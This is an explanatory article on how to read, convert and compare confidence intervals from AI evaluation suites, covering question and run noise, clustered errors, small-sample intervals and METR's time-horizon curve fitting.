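# Comparing and combining confidence intervals from different AI evaluation suites

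## What an error bar on an AI test does and does not say

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, scores an AI system on a set of tasks, usually by the percentage it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and customers and governments use them to judge what the system can do and how safely it behaves. A limited test gives only an estimate, so some publishers include an error bar, a range often written with a ± sign that indicates how far off the estimate might be.

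Two results for the same AI system can disagree. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many companies' systems, ran the same version 16 times and got a mean of 55%, with an error bar of ±3 points. Epoch believes that different evaluation settings explain the gap, but says the exact cause is hard to find because publishers often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Epoch's error bar does not cover differences in settings, because Epoch used the same settings in every run.

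### The basic terms

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks plus the set-up for running them, the scoring rule and the method of analysis. Two organisations can therefore use the same questions and still have different suites. Epoch's version of GPQA Diamond, for instance, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. This rule is strict enough that the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

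The target quantity is the number that an interval should contain. If a child spells 18 of 20 words correctly, a teacher may care about the rate of correct spelling on those 20 words, on all words of similar difficulty, or in the child's letters, and the three rates can differ. For AI tests, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first rate, on the questions in the benchmark, "benchmark accuracy", and the second, on the wider population of similar questions, "generalized accuracy". The third corresponds to the success rate in real use.

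The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the study many times. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes an invented AI system, "Galleon", that answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly, with a standard error of 0.7 points. On another 5,000 questions of the same kind, its score would probably differ by a point or so.

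A confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, when repeated, captures the true value a stated share of the time. For a 95% interval, Miller goes 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, which gives Galleon a range of about 64.1% to 66.9%. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the questions as a draw from an unseen "question universe". If a hundred teams each drew their own questions from that universe and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true average, but no team could tell whether its own did.

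A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a statistical model and a prior, which is the analyst's assumption about that value before seeing the data. Suppose an AI system completes ten tasks out of ten, and the analyst began by treating every success rate as equally likely. If the ten outcomes are independent, the central 95% credible interval runs from about 72% to just under 100%. The usual standard error for the same results is zero, so an interval based on it would have no width. With so little data, a different prior could move the credible interval a long way.

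The bootstrap computes an interval by reusing the test data. The analyst draws questions at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. *Sample What You Say* (2026) used 2,000 repetitions for one AI system on two tests. The half-width (the distance from the middle of an interval to its end) was 0.8 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and 3.3 points on IFEval, which has 541 prompts. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and reserves it for complicated scores or sampling schemes.

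### What the procedure lets vary

A bootstrap over questions resamples the questions but keeps the prompt, the grader and the AI system's recorded answers fixed, so its interval does not account for the effect of using a different prompt or grader. Likewise, an interval from a formula covers only the sources of error that its procedure lets vary.

Some recent papers state the limits of their intervals. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark of belief revision, reports 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap repetitions that resample its 221 source stories. It averages over 36 pairings of an AI system with a prompt, which stay the same in every repetition. The paper says the intervals reflect uncertainty about the stories for that fixed group and do not establish small differences between individual systems. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on a reduced sample of a larger benchmark,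 holds five completed runs fixed and notes that its intervals leave out uncertainty over future runs.

An interval's width also depends on which quantity it estimates, even when the data are identical. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares 95% intervals for several AI systems on GPQA Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy (on the wider population of questions) are wider than those for benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own questions), because they also account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of systems differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The benchmark interval is narrower because it covers only the benchmark's own questions, which doesn't make it the better measurement.

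### Four kinds of error

Sampling noise is the error that comes from testing an AI system on a limited number of questions and runs. It consists of question noise, which depends on which questions were drawn, and run noise, which arises because the system may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

Model-choice error comes from the statistical model, the equations and assumptions used to calculate the reported number from raw results. Two analysts with the same results can choose different equations and publish different numbers, each with a tight interval. Similarly, two people predicting a child's adult height from past measurements might extend a straight line or draw a curve that levels off, and measuring the child more precisely won't show which is right. The time horizons published by METR, a non-profit evaluator, also depend on a fitted curve. The choice of statistical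 model can affect the interval even when it barely changes the score. In NIST's comparison, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question gave scores similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrow interval overstates the precision.

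Set-up variation is the change in a score caused by using a different prompt, provider, grader, scoring rule or scaffold (the software that gives an AI system tools and manages its steps). Published error bars often omit it because most suites use only one set-up. Repeating a test in that set-up doesn't show how much the score would change in another.

The effect can be large. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a new system's tests) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of cases through the programming interface with no system prompt (standing instructions). On the claude.ai website, which adds such instructions, it did so in 94% (± 7%). The two set-ups' scores differ by 34 points, and neither error bar reaches the other score.

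The deployment gap is the difference between performance on the test and performance in real use. Test results alone cannot show how large it is, because they include no data from real use. A learner who passes a driving test on dry, quiet roads may do worse on a motorway in winter. AI tests can also understate performance in real use. OpenAI built some of the safety tests for GPT-5.5 from cases that its earlier systems handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

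### Which bars publishers print

Error-bar reporting varies, sometimes within one document. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. It gives 95% intervals for an analysis of about 20,000 real conversations per system on each of two products, and 95% bootstrap intervals for its automated behavioural audit. The tables on refusals and child safety use a ± that their captions do not define, and the summary table of capability scores has no error bars.

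Epoch AI plots one standard error either side of the mean and describes this as a "confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error". The description is accurate, but a reader who notices only "confidence interval" may assume it is a 95% interval.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo finds that developers who plot error bars usually plot one standard error. He cites Google DeepMind, which reports accuracy ± standard error for a mathematics system, and Scale AI, whose leaderboard labels its bars only as a "range". METR's time-horizon chart was the only report he had seen that used 95% intervals for its error bars. He also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Even a labelled interval can have the wrong width. Miller judged that the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 systems were probably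 too narrow for some tests and too wide for others.

Authors can easily make clear what their error bars mean. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist under which authors should state which factors the bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may use bars of one standard error if they label them.

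### Putting bars on the same footing

Before comparing two error bars, a reader should convert them to the same confidence level. If the error roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), an interval of one standard error either side of the estimate has a confidence level of about 68%. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. Multiplying the half-width of a 90% interval by 1.96/1.645, or about 1.19, therefore gives the half-width of the 95% interval. For example, a score of 70% with a 90% interval of 65% to 75% has a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%.

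| Published bar | Approximate coverage | Multiply half-width by this to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard error | 68% | 1.96 |
| 90% interval | 90% | 1.19 |
| 95% interval | 95% | 1.00 |
| ± 2 standard errors | 95.4% | 0.98 |
| 99% interval | 99% | 0.76 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, with standard errors between 1.6 and 2 points. If both standard errors are 1.6 points, the one-standard-error bars (54.2% to 57.4% and 50.7% to 53.9%) do not overlap, but the 95% intervals (52.7% to 58.9% and 49.2% to 55.4%) do.

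Overlap is a poor test of difference in either case. If two bars are equally long and their errors are independent, 95% intervals that just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo points out. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems were actually equally good.) The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.16 for bars of one standard error that just touch.

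If a publisher reports the standard deviation of five run scores, dividing it by the square root of five gives the standard error of their mean, which reflects only run noise. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96. *AMLworld-Compact* reports both the spread between runs and the standard error from sampling. Neither is consistently larger, so one cannot substitute for the other.

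The multipliers also fail when the error is far from normal. This is most common with scores near 0% or 100%. The claude.ai result of 94% ± 7%, for example, has an upper end of 101%, which is impossible for a success rate. The multipliers also fail for asymmetric intervals. One interval in *AMLworld-Compact* runs from 1.0015 to 1.0458 around an estimate of 1.0188, so its upper arm is about 1.5 times as long as its lower arm, and no single standard error describes both. *AMLworld-Compact* also describes its intervals as conservative, so they may cover more than 95%, and dividing their half-widths by 1.96 would tend to overstate the standard error. In cases like these, it is better to ask for the question-level results and compute a new interval.

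Converting an error bar to another confidence level cannot add a source of error that the original procedure held fixed. If the ±3 points on Epoch's GPQA Diamond result is one standard error, as in its plots, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 61%, and Anthropic's 65% is still outside. Widening the interval to 3.3 standard errors on each side would include 65%, at a nominal confidence level of 99.9%. That level would mean very little, because the extra width would be based on variation among questions and runs, which does not show how another prompt would have changed the score. Measuring that effect requires running the AI system with another prompt.

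## Measuring sampling noise: questions, runs and clusters

Evaluators can measure sampling noise without changing a test's set-up, but they need the score on each question and, ideally, more than one run. How much of the noise belongs in the interval depends on the quantity they want to estimate, so they need to choose that quantity first.

### Choosing the target quantity

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that an average score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions like them. Each needs its own standard error. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. The same interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, which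 treats the questions as fixed.

Sometimes people care only about performance on a fixed set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are all public and a set of important unsolved problems. For most tests, Wang argues, people care about the underlying ability, so the confidence interval must account for the choice of questions.

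The wider population of questions is usually hypothetical, which makes it hard to check whether a benchmark resembles a random draw from it. *AMLworld-Compact*, which tests whether AI systems can spot money laundering in simulated bank transfers, is an exception because it samples from two existing test sets of more than a million transfers each. From one of them, it keeps all 1,251 illicit transfers and adds two legitimate transfers for each. It weights every transfer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without the weights, a rule that flags every transfer has a precision (the share of flagged transfers that are illicit) of 33.3%, compared with 0.123% in the full set.

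Because the full set exists, the researchers could also check their intervals, which few suites allow. Using two conventional fraud detectors, they drew 500 samples for each configuration and counted how often the interval contained the full-set value. The interval contained it in 99.6% to 100% of draws, so the intervals were wider than a 95% level requires.

The number of attempts per question also affects what is being estimated. Wang imagines two AI systems, one that answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If each system answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, both can score 100%. A confidence interval for the single-attempt success rate does not apply to that score.

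### Separating question noise from run noise

Suppose an AI system answers 200 right-or-wrong questions once and scores 70%. It might know 140 of the answers and always miss the other 60. A second run would then give 70% again, and only different questions could change the score. Or it might have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case all the noise comes from the run. An evaluator needs at least two answers per question to distinguish these cases.

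With repeated answers, the evaluator can apply the law of total variance, as Wang does. Let pᵢ be the chance that the AI system answers question i correctly, and let p be the average of these chances. Then:

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question. On the right, the question variance measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and the run variance measures how much answers to the same question vary between runs. Wang calls these "data variance" and "prediction variance".

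For n questions with K runs each, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √((question variance + run variance/K)/n). The standard error for benchmark accuracy excludes the question variance, so it is √(run variance/(nK)).

In the 70% example the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.12 of this is question variance and 0.09 is run variance. Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives these 95% half-widths, in percentage points:

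| Test | Questions like these | Only these questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | ±6.4 | ±4.2 |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | ±5.1 | ±1.9 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | ±4.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |

The ±5.1 and ±1.9 for 200 questions and five runs come from the same 1,000 answers. If one publisher reported ±5.1 and another ±1.9, a reader might think the second had measured more precisely, although both had the same evidence. For generalized accuracy, collecting one answer to each of 1,000 different questions would have reduced the half-width from ±5.1 to ±2.8.

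To estimate the run variance from K answers per question, the evaluator takes each question's share of correct answers, q, and averages q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1) over the questions. The variance of the shares overstates the question variance because each share contains run noise. In the example, the shares from five runs would have a variance of about 0.138, and subtracting the run noise of 0.09/5 leaves a question variance of 0.12. Wang tested how much this correction matters on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, using about 1,000 answers per question as the reference. When he estimated the noise in the difference between two AI systems from five answers per question, omitting the correction left a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

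An evaluator who only needs the ±5.1 can skip the subtraction. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question and calculating the standard error across those averages, which already includes the right amount of run noise.

A common way to estimate run noise is to measure the spread of the runs' overall scores, but this is imprecise when there are few runs. Wang simulates five runs of 100 questions in which every answer is a coin toss. The variance estimated from the five overall scores is typically off by about 70%, whereas the variance estimated from the question-level results for the same 500 answers is off by about 3%.

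### NIST's mixed-model method

Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version for right-or-wrong answers, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) equal the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. Generalized accuracy is the success rate averaged over the whole curve, including levels of difficulty missing from the benchmark.

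Besides getting narrower intervals, analysts can learn about the benchmark from the fitted difficulties. Keller and colleagues applied the method to simulated data and to 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA Diamond, the models found the chemistry questions particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. Someone who wrote new questions to match those labels might therefore produce a test that is harder or easier for AI systems than the original.

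The fitted statistical model also separates question variance from run variance. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had almost the same average score, about 83%, across a set of AI systems, but differed in both kinds of variance. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is valid. NIST reports that the systems answered each question more consistently on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies", but their performance varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies", and extra questions would help more on "Penguins in a Table".

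### When run noise is larger

Extra runs reduce only the run noise, so their value depends on how much of the total variance comes from run noise. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. In the 200-question example, run noise is a smaller share, 43%, and five runs reduce the total variance by 34%.

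For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests eliminating run noise by using the probability that the AI system gives to the correct option as the score, instead of sampling an answer.

Wang measured noise in more than 100,000 pairs of AI systems and found that when two systems answer the same questions, the difference between their scores usually contains more run noise than question noise. Questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the question noise cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but the run noise of both systems remains. On MATH500, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. For versions of a system trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, it was about a sixth of the run part.

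The finding does not apply to the score of a single AI system, where no noise cancels. Under the distribution that Wang fits to question-level success rates (a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p), question variance and run variance are equal for one system. He also finds that better systems tend to answer more questions correctly either nearly always or nearly never, which increases question noise as a share of the total.

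The temperature setting shifts noise between runs and questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's evenly spread case helps to explain this. If the questions are true-or-false and the temperature is zero, the AI system always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs now give identical results, but the score is no more precise as an estimate of generalized accuracy, and extra runs can't make it more precise.

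Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between one-third and one, its average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. Wang found less run noise than he expected in some Llama results, and he thinks faulty settings were probably the cause.

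### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far require the questions to be independent. Many tests break this condition by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one problem into several languages. An AI system that misunderstands a passage may get every question about that passage wrong.

Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into AI evaluation in 2024. The analyst subtracts the average score from each question's score, then multiplies the two differences for every pair of questions in the same group. The clustered squared standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus twice the sum of these products divided by n², where n is the total number of questions and each pair is counted once. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

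Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic systems on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about written passages, and each problem in MGSM appears in ten languages. The last column below shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
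|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but is worth almost three times as many independent ones, for these systems at least.

When each group has m questions and the scores within a group have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). MGSM's ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If the 200 questions in the earlier example came from 40 passages, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the half-width of ±5.1 would become ±7.6.

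Repeated runs of the same question also form a group. An analyst who treats the 1,000 answers in the example (200 questions, five runs each) as independent gets an interval of ±2.8. This is too narrow for generalized accuracy, where it should be ±5.1, and too wide for benchmark accuracy, where it should be ±1.9.

The bootstrap can also account for groups if the analyst resamples whole groups. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that does this for questions about a shared passage and for repeated answers. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at several levels. The analyst draws groups at random with replacement, then questions within each chosen group, then runs within each chosen question, and forms the interval from the recalculated scores as in an ordinary bootstrap. The resampled levels contribute to the interval's width, and the levels held fixed become part of the target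 quantity.

Resampling every level can count some noise twice. In the 200-question example, resampling the questions and keeping their five runs together gives the correct ±5.1, because the question averages already contain run noise. Resampling the runs as well gives about ±5.4. Holding the questions fixed and resampling only the runs gives about ±1.7, slightly below the correct ±1.9, because resampling from only five answers per question understates the spread of all possible answers. With a single run per question, this last method would give zero.

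### Small suites and near-perfect scores

If an AI system succeeds on 20 tasks out of 20, the simple formula gives an interval with no width. So does the bootstrap, because every resampled set contains only successes. Yet a system with a true success rate of 95% would score 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate rather than from the observed score. For n successes in n tasks, the lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), so 20 out of 20 gives 84% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, and gives 83% to 100%. Chandrahas implements both in *evalci* and checks them against an established statistics package.

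The simple formula can also fail when the score is not perfect. If the true success rate is 95% and there are 20 independent tasks, the formula's nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it about 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval about 98%. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below its stated level, but the interval is somewhat wider as a result.

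Wang treats the normal approximation as adequate for more than about 100 questions. This works for middling scores but isn't safe near 0% or 100%. A system with a true success rate of 99% gets a perfect score on 100 questions about 37% of the time, and the normal-approximation interval then has zero width. The number of failures (or successes, if the score is close to zero) therefore matters as well as the number of questions.

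The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals require independent right-or-wrong results, as Chandrahas notes. Suppose the AI system answers 20 questions five times each and is always correct. Entering 100 successes in 100 trials into the Wilson formula gives a lower end of 96%, which is defensible for the success rate on those 20 questions. For the success rate on similar questions, the safer lower end is 84%, which comes from entering 20 successes in 20 trials, because the sample contains only 20 questions.

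Small suites are common for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), partly because the tasks are expensive to write and run. Wang argues that the usual statistical standards apply to these suites once systems succeed on some of the tasks. He accepts that a sample of one is enough in extreme cases, such as when a system solves an important open problem, because a system can't guess its way through a task that hard.

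### How published suites report sampling noise

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports question noise and run noise in separate intervals. The suite contains 100 software tasks written by practising engineers, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Seven AI systems attempted each task five times. The task-sampling interval is the average score ± 1.96 standard errors, calculated across the task averages. The run-to-run interval uses the spread of the five overall scores. The table below also gives the paper's average standard deviation within a task, which measures how much runs of the same task differ. The last column gives the smallest run-to-run half-width consistent with that standard deviation. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

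| AI system | Score | Task-sampling | Run-to-run | Spread within a task | Implied run-to-run, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 13.6 | ±1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 7.3 | ±0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 16.9 | ±1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 11.0 | ±1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 10.9 | ±1.0 |
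| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 13.0 | ±1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 10.1 | ±0.9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the largest spread within tasks but the narrowest run-to-run interval, at ±0.4. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that its variability averages out across tasks, but this is also true of the other systems, and a spread of 16.9 points over 500 runs implies a half-width of at least 1.5. It is more likely that the five overall scores happened to fall close together, which is the weakness Wang identified in this method. With only five scores, the multiplier should also be about 2.8 instead of 1.96, so all the run-to-run intervals are about 30% too narrow.

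Even after this correction, most of the sampling noise in these scores comes from the choice of tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe the task-sampling intervals as two to ten times as wide as the run-to-run intervals. The upper figure depends on Claude Fable 5.1, but the ratio for the other six systems is still between 2.4 and 3.7.

Adding the two intervals would count run noise twice, because the task averages already contain it. For Claude Opus 5.5, subtracting the squared run-to-run half-width from the squared task-sampling half-width and taking the square root leaves about ±4.3, so even unlimited runs would barely improve on the published ±4.7.

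The task-sampling intervals may still be too narrow because the formula requires independent tasks. Only 17 engineers wrote the final 100 tasks, and tasks by the same engineer may be hard in similar ways. The team also selected tasks because they were hard for current AI systems. The intervals therefore apply to other tasks chosen in the same way, which are probably harder than a typical request to a software engineer.

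Other suites report only run noise. Wang criticises the 2026 Terminal-Bench paper for including only this noise in its confidence intervals, since the ranking also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Vrdoljak and colleagues include their run-to-run intervals partly so that readers can compare them with Terminal-Bench's. The Terminal-Bench intervals are therefore comparable to the ±1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, not its ±4.7.

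Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) resample whole benchmarks in *TraceDance*. They built 107 small benchmarks from records of real agent sessions, each targeting undesirable behaviour such as retrying a failed command unchanged, and compared nine AI systems on 4,065 test cases. To calculate the intervals, they draw 107 benchmarks with replacement, recalculate the pass rates and repeat this 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 passes 33.5% of cases, with a 95% interval of 28.7% to 38.2%. Treating all the cases as independent would give an interval of only about 1.5 points either side. The wider interval suits a reader who wants to know how the system would do on other behaviours of this kind.

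Resampling the cases within each benchmark as well made the intervals slightly wider, which fits the double counting described above. How much the resampling unit matters depends on the quantity being estimated. Min and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol favours its own answers when grading, and estimated a preference of 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Resampling cases gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.25, while resampling benchmarks gives 0.17 to 0.27. Even whole benchmarks may not be independent, because 87 of the 107 belong to 28 families of behaviour.

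### Questions to ask of a published interval

- Does the interval allow for a different draw of questions? If the publisher doesn't say, compare it with 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. For a score of 50% on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a coding test, this gives ±7.7. A published ±2 would suggest that the interval covers run noise only. The check works for right-or-wrong scores. Partial credit usually reduces the variance, and for Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE the formula gives ±9.2, about twice the correct figure.
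- How many times did the AI system answer each question, and did the analyst average those answers before calculating the standard error? An analyst who counted every answer as a separate question will have the wrong width.
- How many independent groups are there? The relevant number may be passages, authors, software projects or types of behaviour. If there are only a few, the interval is unreliable even if there are thousands of questions.
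- How many failures did the AI system have? If there were only a handful, or none, ask for a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval.
- Which runs did the publisher leave out? Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output length, including 27 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their scores therefore describe runs that finish within the limits. A user whose runs sometimes hit those limits may see a lower success rate.
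- Are the question-level results available? With several answers per question and a label for each group, a reader can calculate the interval for either target quantity and need not rely on the publisher's choice.

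## Measuring the effect of the statistical model

METR's time horizons come from a fitted curve. They are the best-documented case of model-choice error because METR publishes its data and several people inside and outside the organisation have refitted the curve.

### From task results to a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI system attempts software tasks that each carry a human time, the time a skilled professional needs to complete them. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and their human times run from about a second to 30 hours. The AI system usually attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then assumes that the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises, along an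 S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The analysis estimates h and β for each AI system. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which the success probability p is one-half. The slope, β, sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On this curve, the system succeeds on 98% of one-minute tasks, 91% of 15-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The success rate on even the longest tasks in the suite is therefore not far below 50%, and few results show where the system starts to fail.

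Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026), in a post by Kwa on the limits of the measure, points out that an AI system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

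### What METR's interval covers

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000). The interval therefore covers question noise and run noise. Every sample uses the same kind of curve, weighting rule, human times and scaffold, so the interval leaves out any error in these.

Even so, the intervals are wide. Kwa says that they have usually extended a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent systems. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours seems to be the value before a correction described below.) Since May 2026, METR has warned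 on its page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

In January 2026, the effect of the tasks became visible when METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 systems. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its interval narrowed from 110–1,268 to 170–729 minutes, mainly because the suite now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Most new estimates fell inside the old intervals, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval of 4.0–16.1 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the quantity being estimated also changed.

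Some of the precision comes from assuming a logistic curve, which lets results on five-minute tasks help fix the point where success reaches 50%, even if that point is at five hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) describes a refit without this assumption. He estimated the success rate at each task length using only tasks of similar length, and his interval included every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50%. The trend over time looked much the same, but the intervals were somewhat wider.

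The assumption can also fit the data badly in places. Shash42 notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and on none of the six lasting two to four hours. A smooth curve cannot fit such a drop, and METR's curve put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes even though the system succeeded on most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

### The correction of March 2026

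On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how its program fitted the curve. METR explained the error later that month in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note by the statistician Alexander Barry. The program should have maximised the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed results are under a given curve. Instead it maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, on purpose to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow by pulling the slope towards zero.

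A strong AI system succeeds on most of the suite, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. For weak systems, the penalty tended to make the horizon too short. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. Readers could not have detected the error from the published intervals, because the bootstrap repeated it in every sample.

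In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested ten combinations of task weights and regularization strengths and found little effect on the predicted date at which AI systems would reach a one-month horizon. That result concerned the long-run trend, at a time when the best system had a horizon of under two hours. It did not show that these choices would have little effect on the estimated horizon of a single system near the upper end of the suite.

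### Other curves for the same results

METR also fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve. They include:

- a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems;
- a logistic curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, even on trivial tasks;
- Cauchy and Weibull curves, which have different shapes;
- fits that minimise squared error instead of maximising likelihood;
- smoothers and rolling averages that assume no particular formula.

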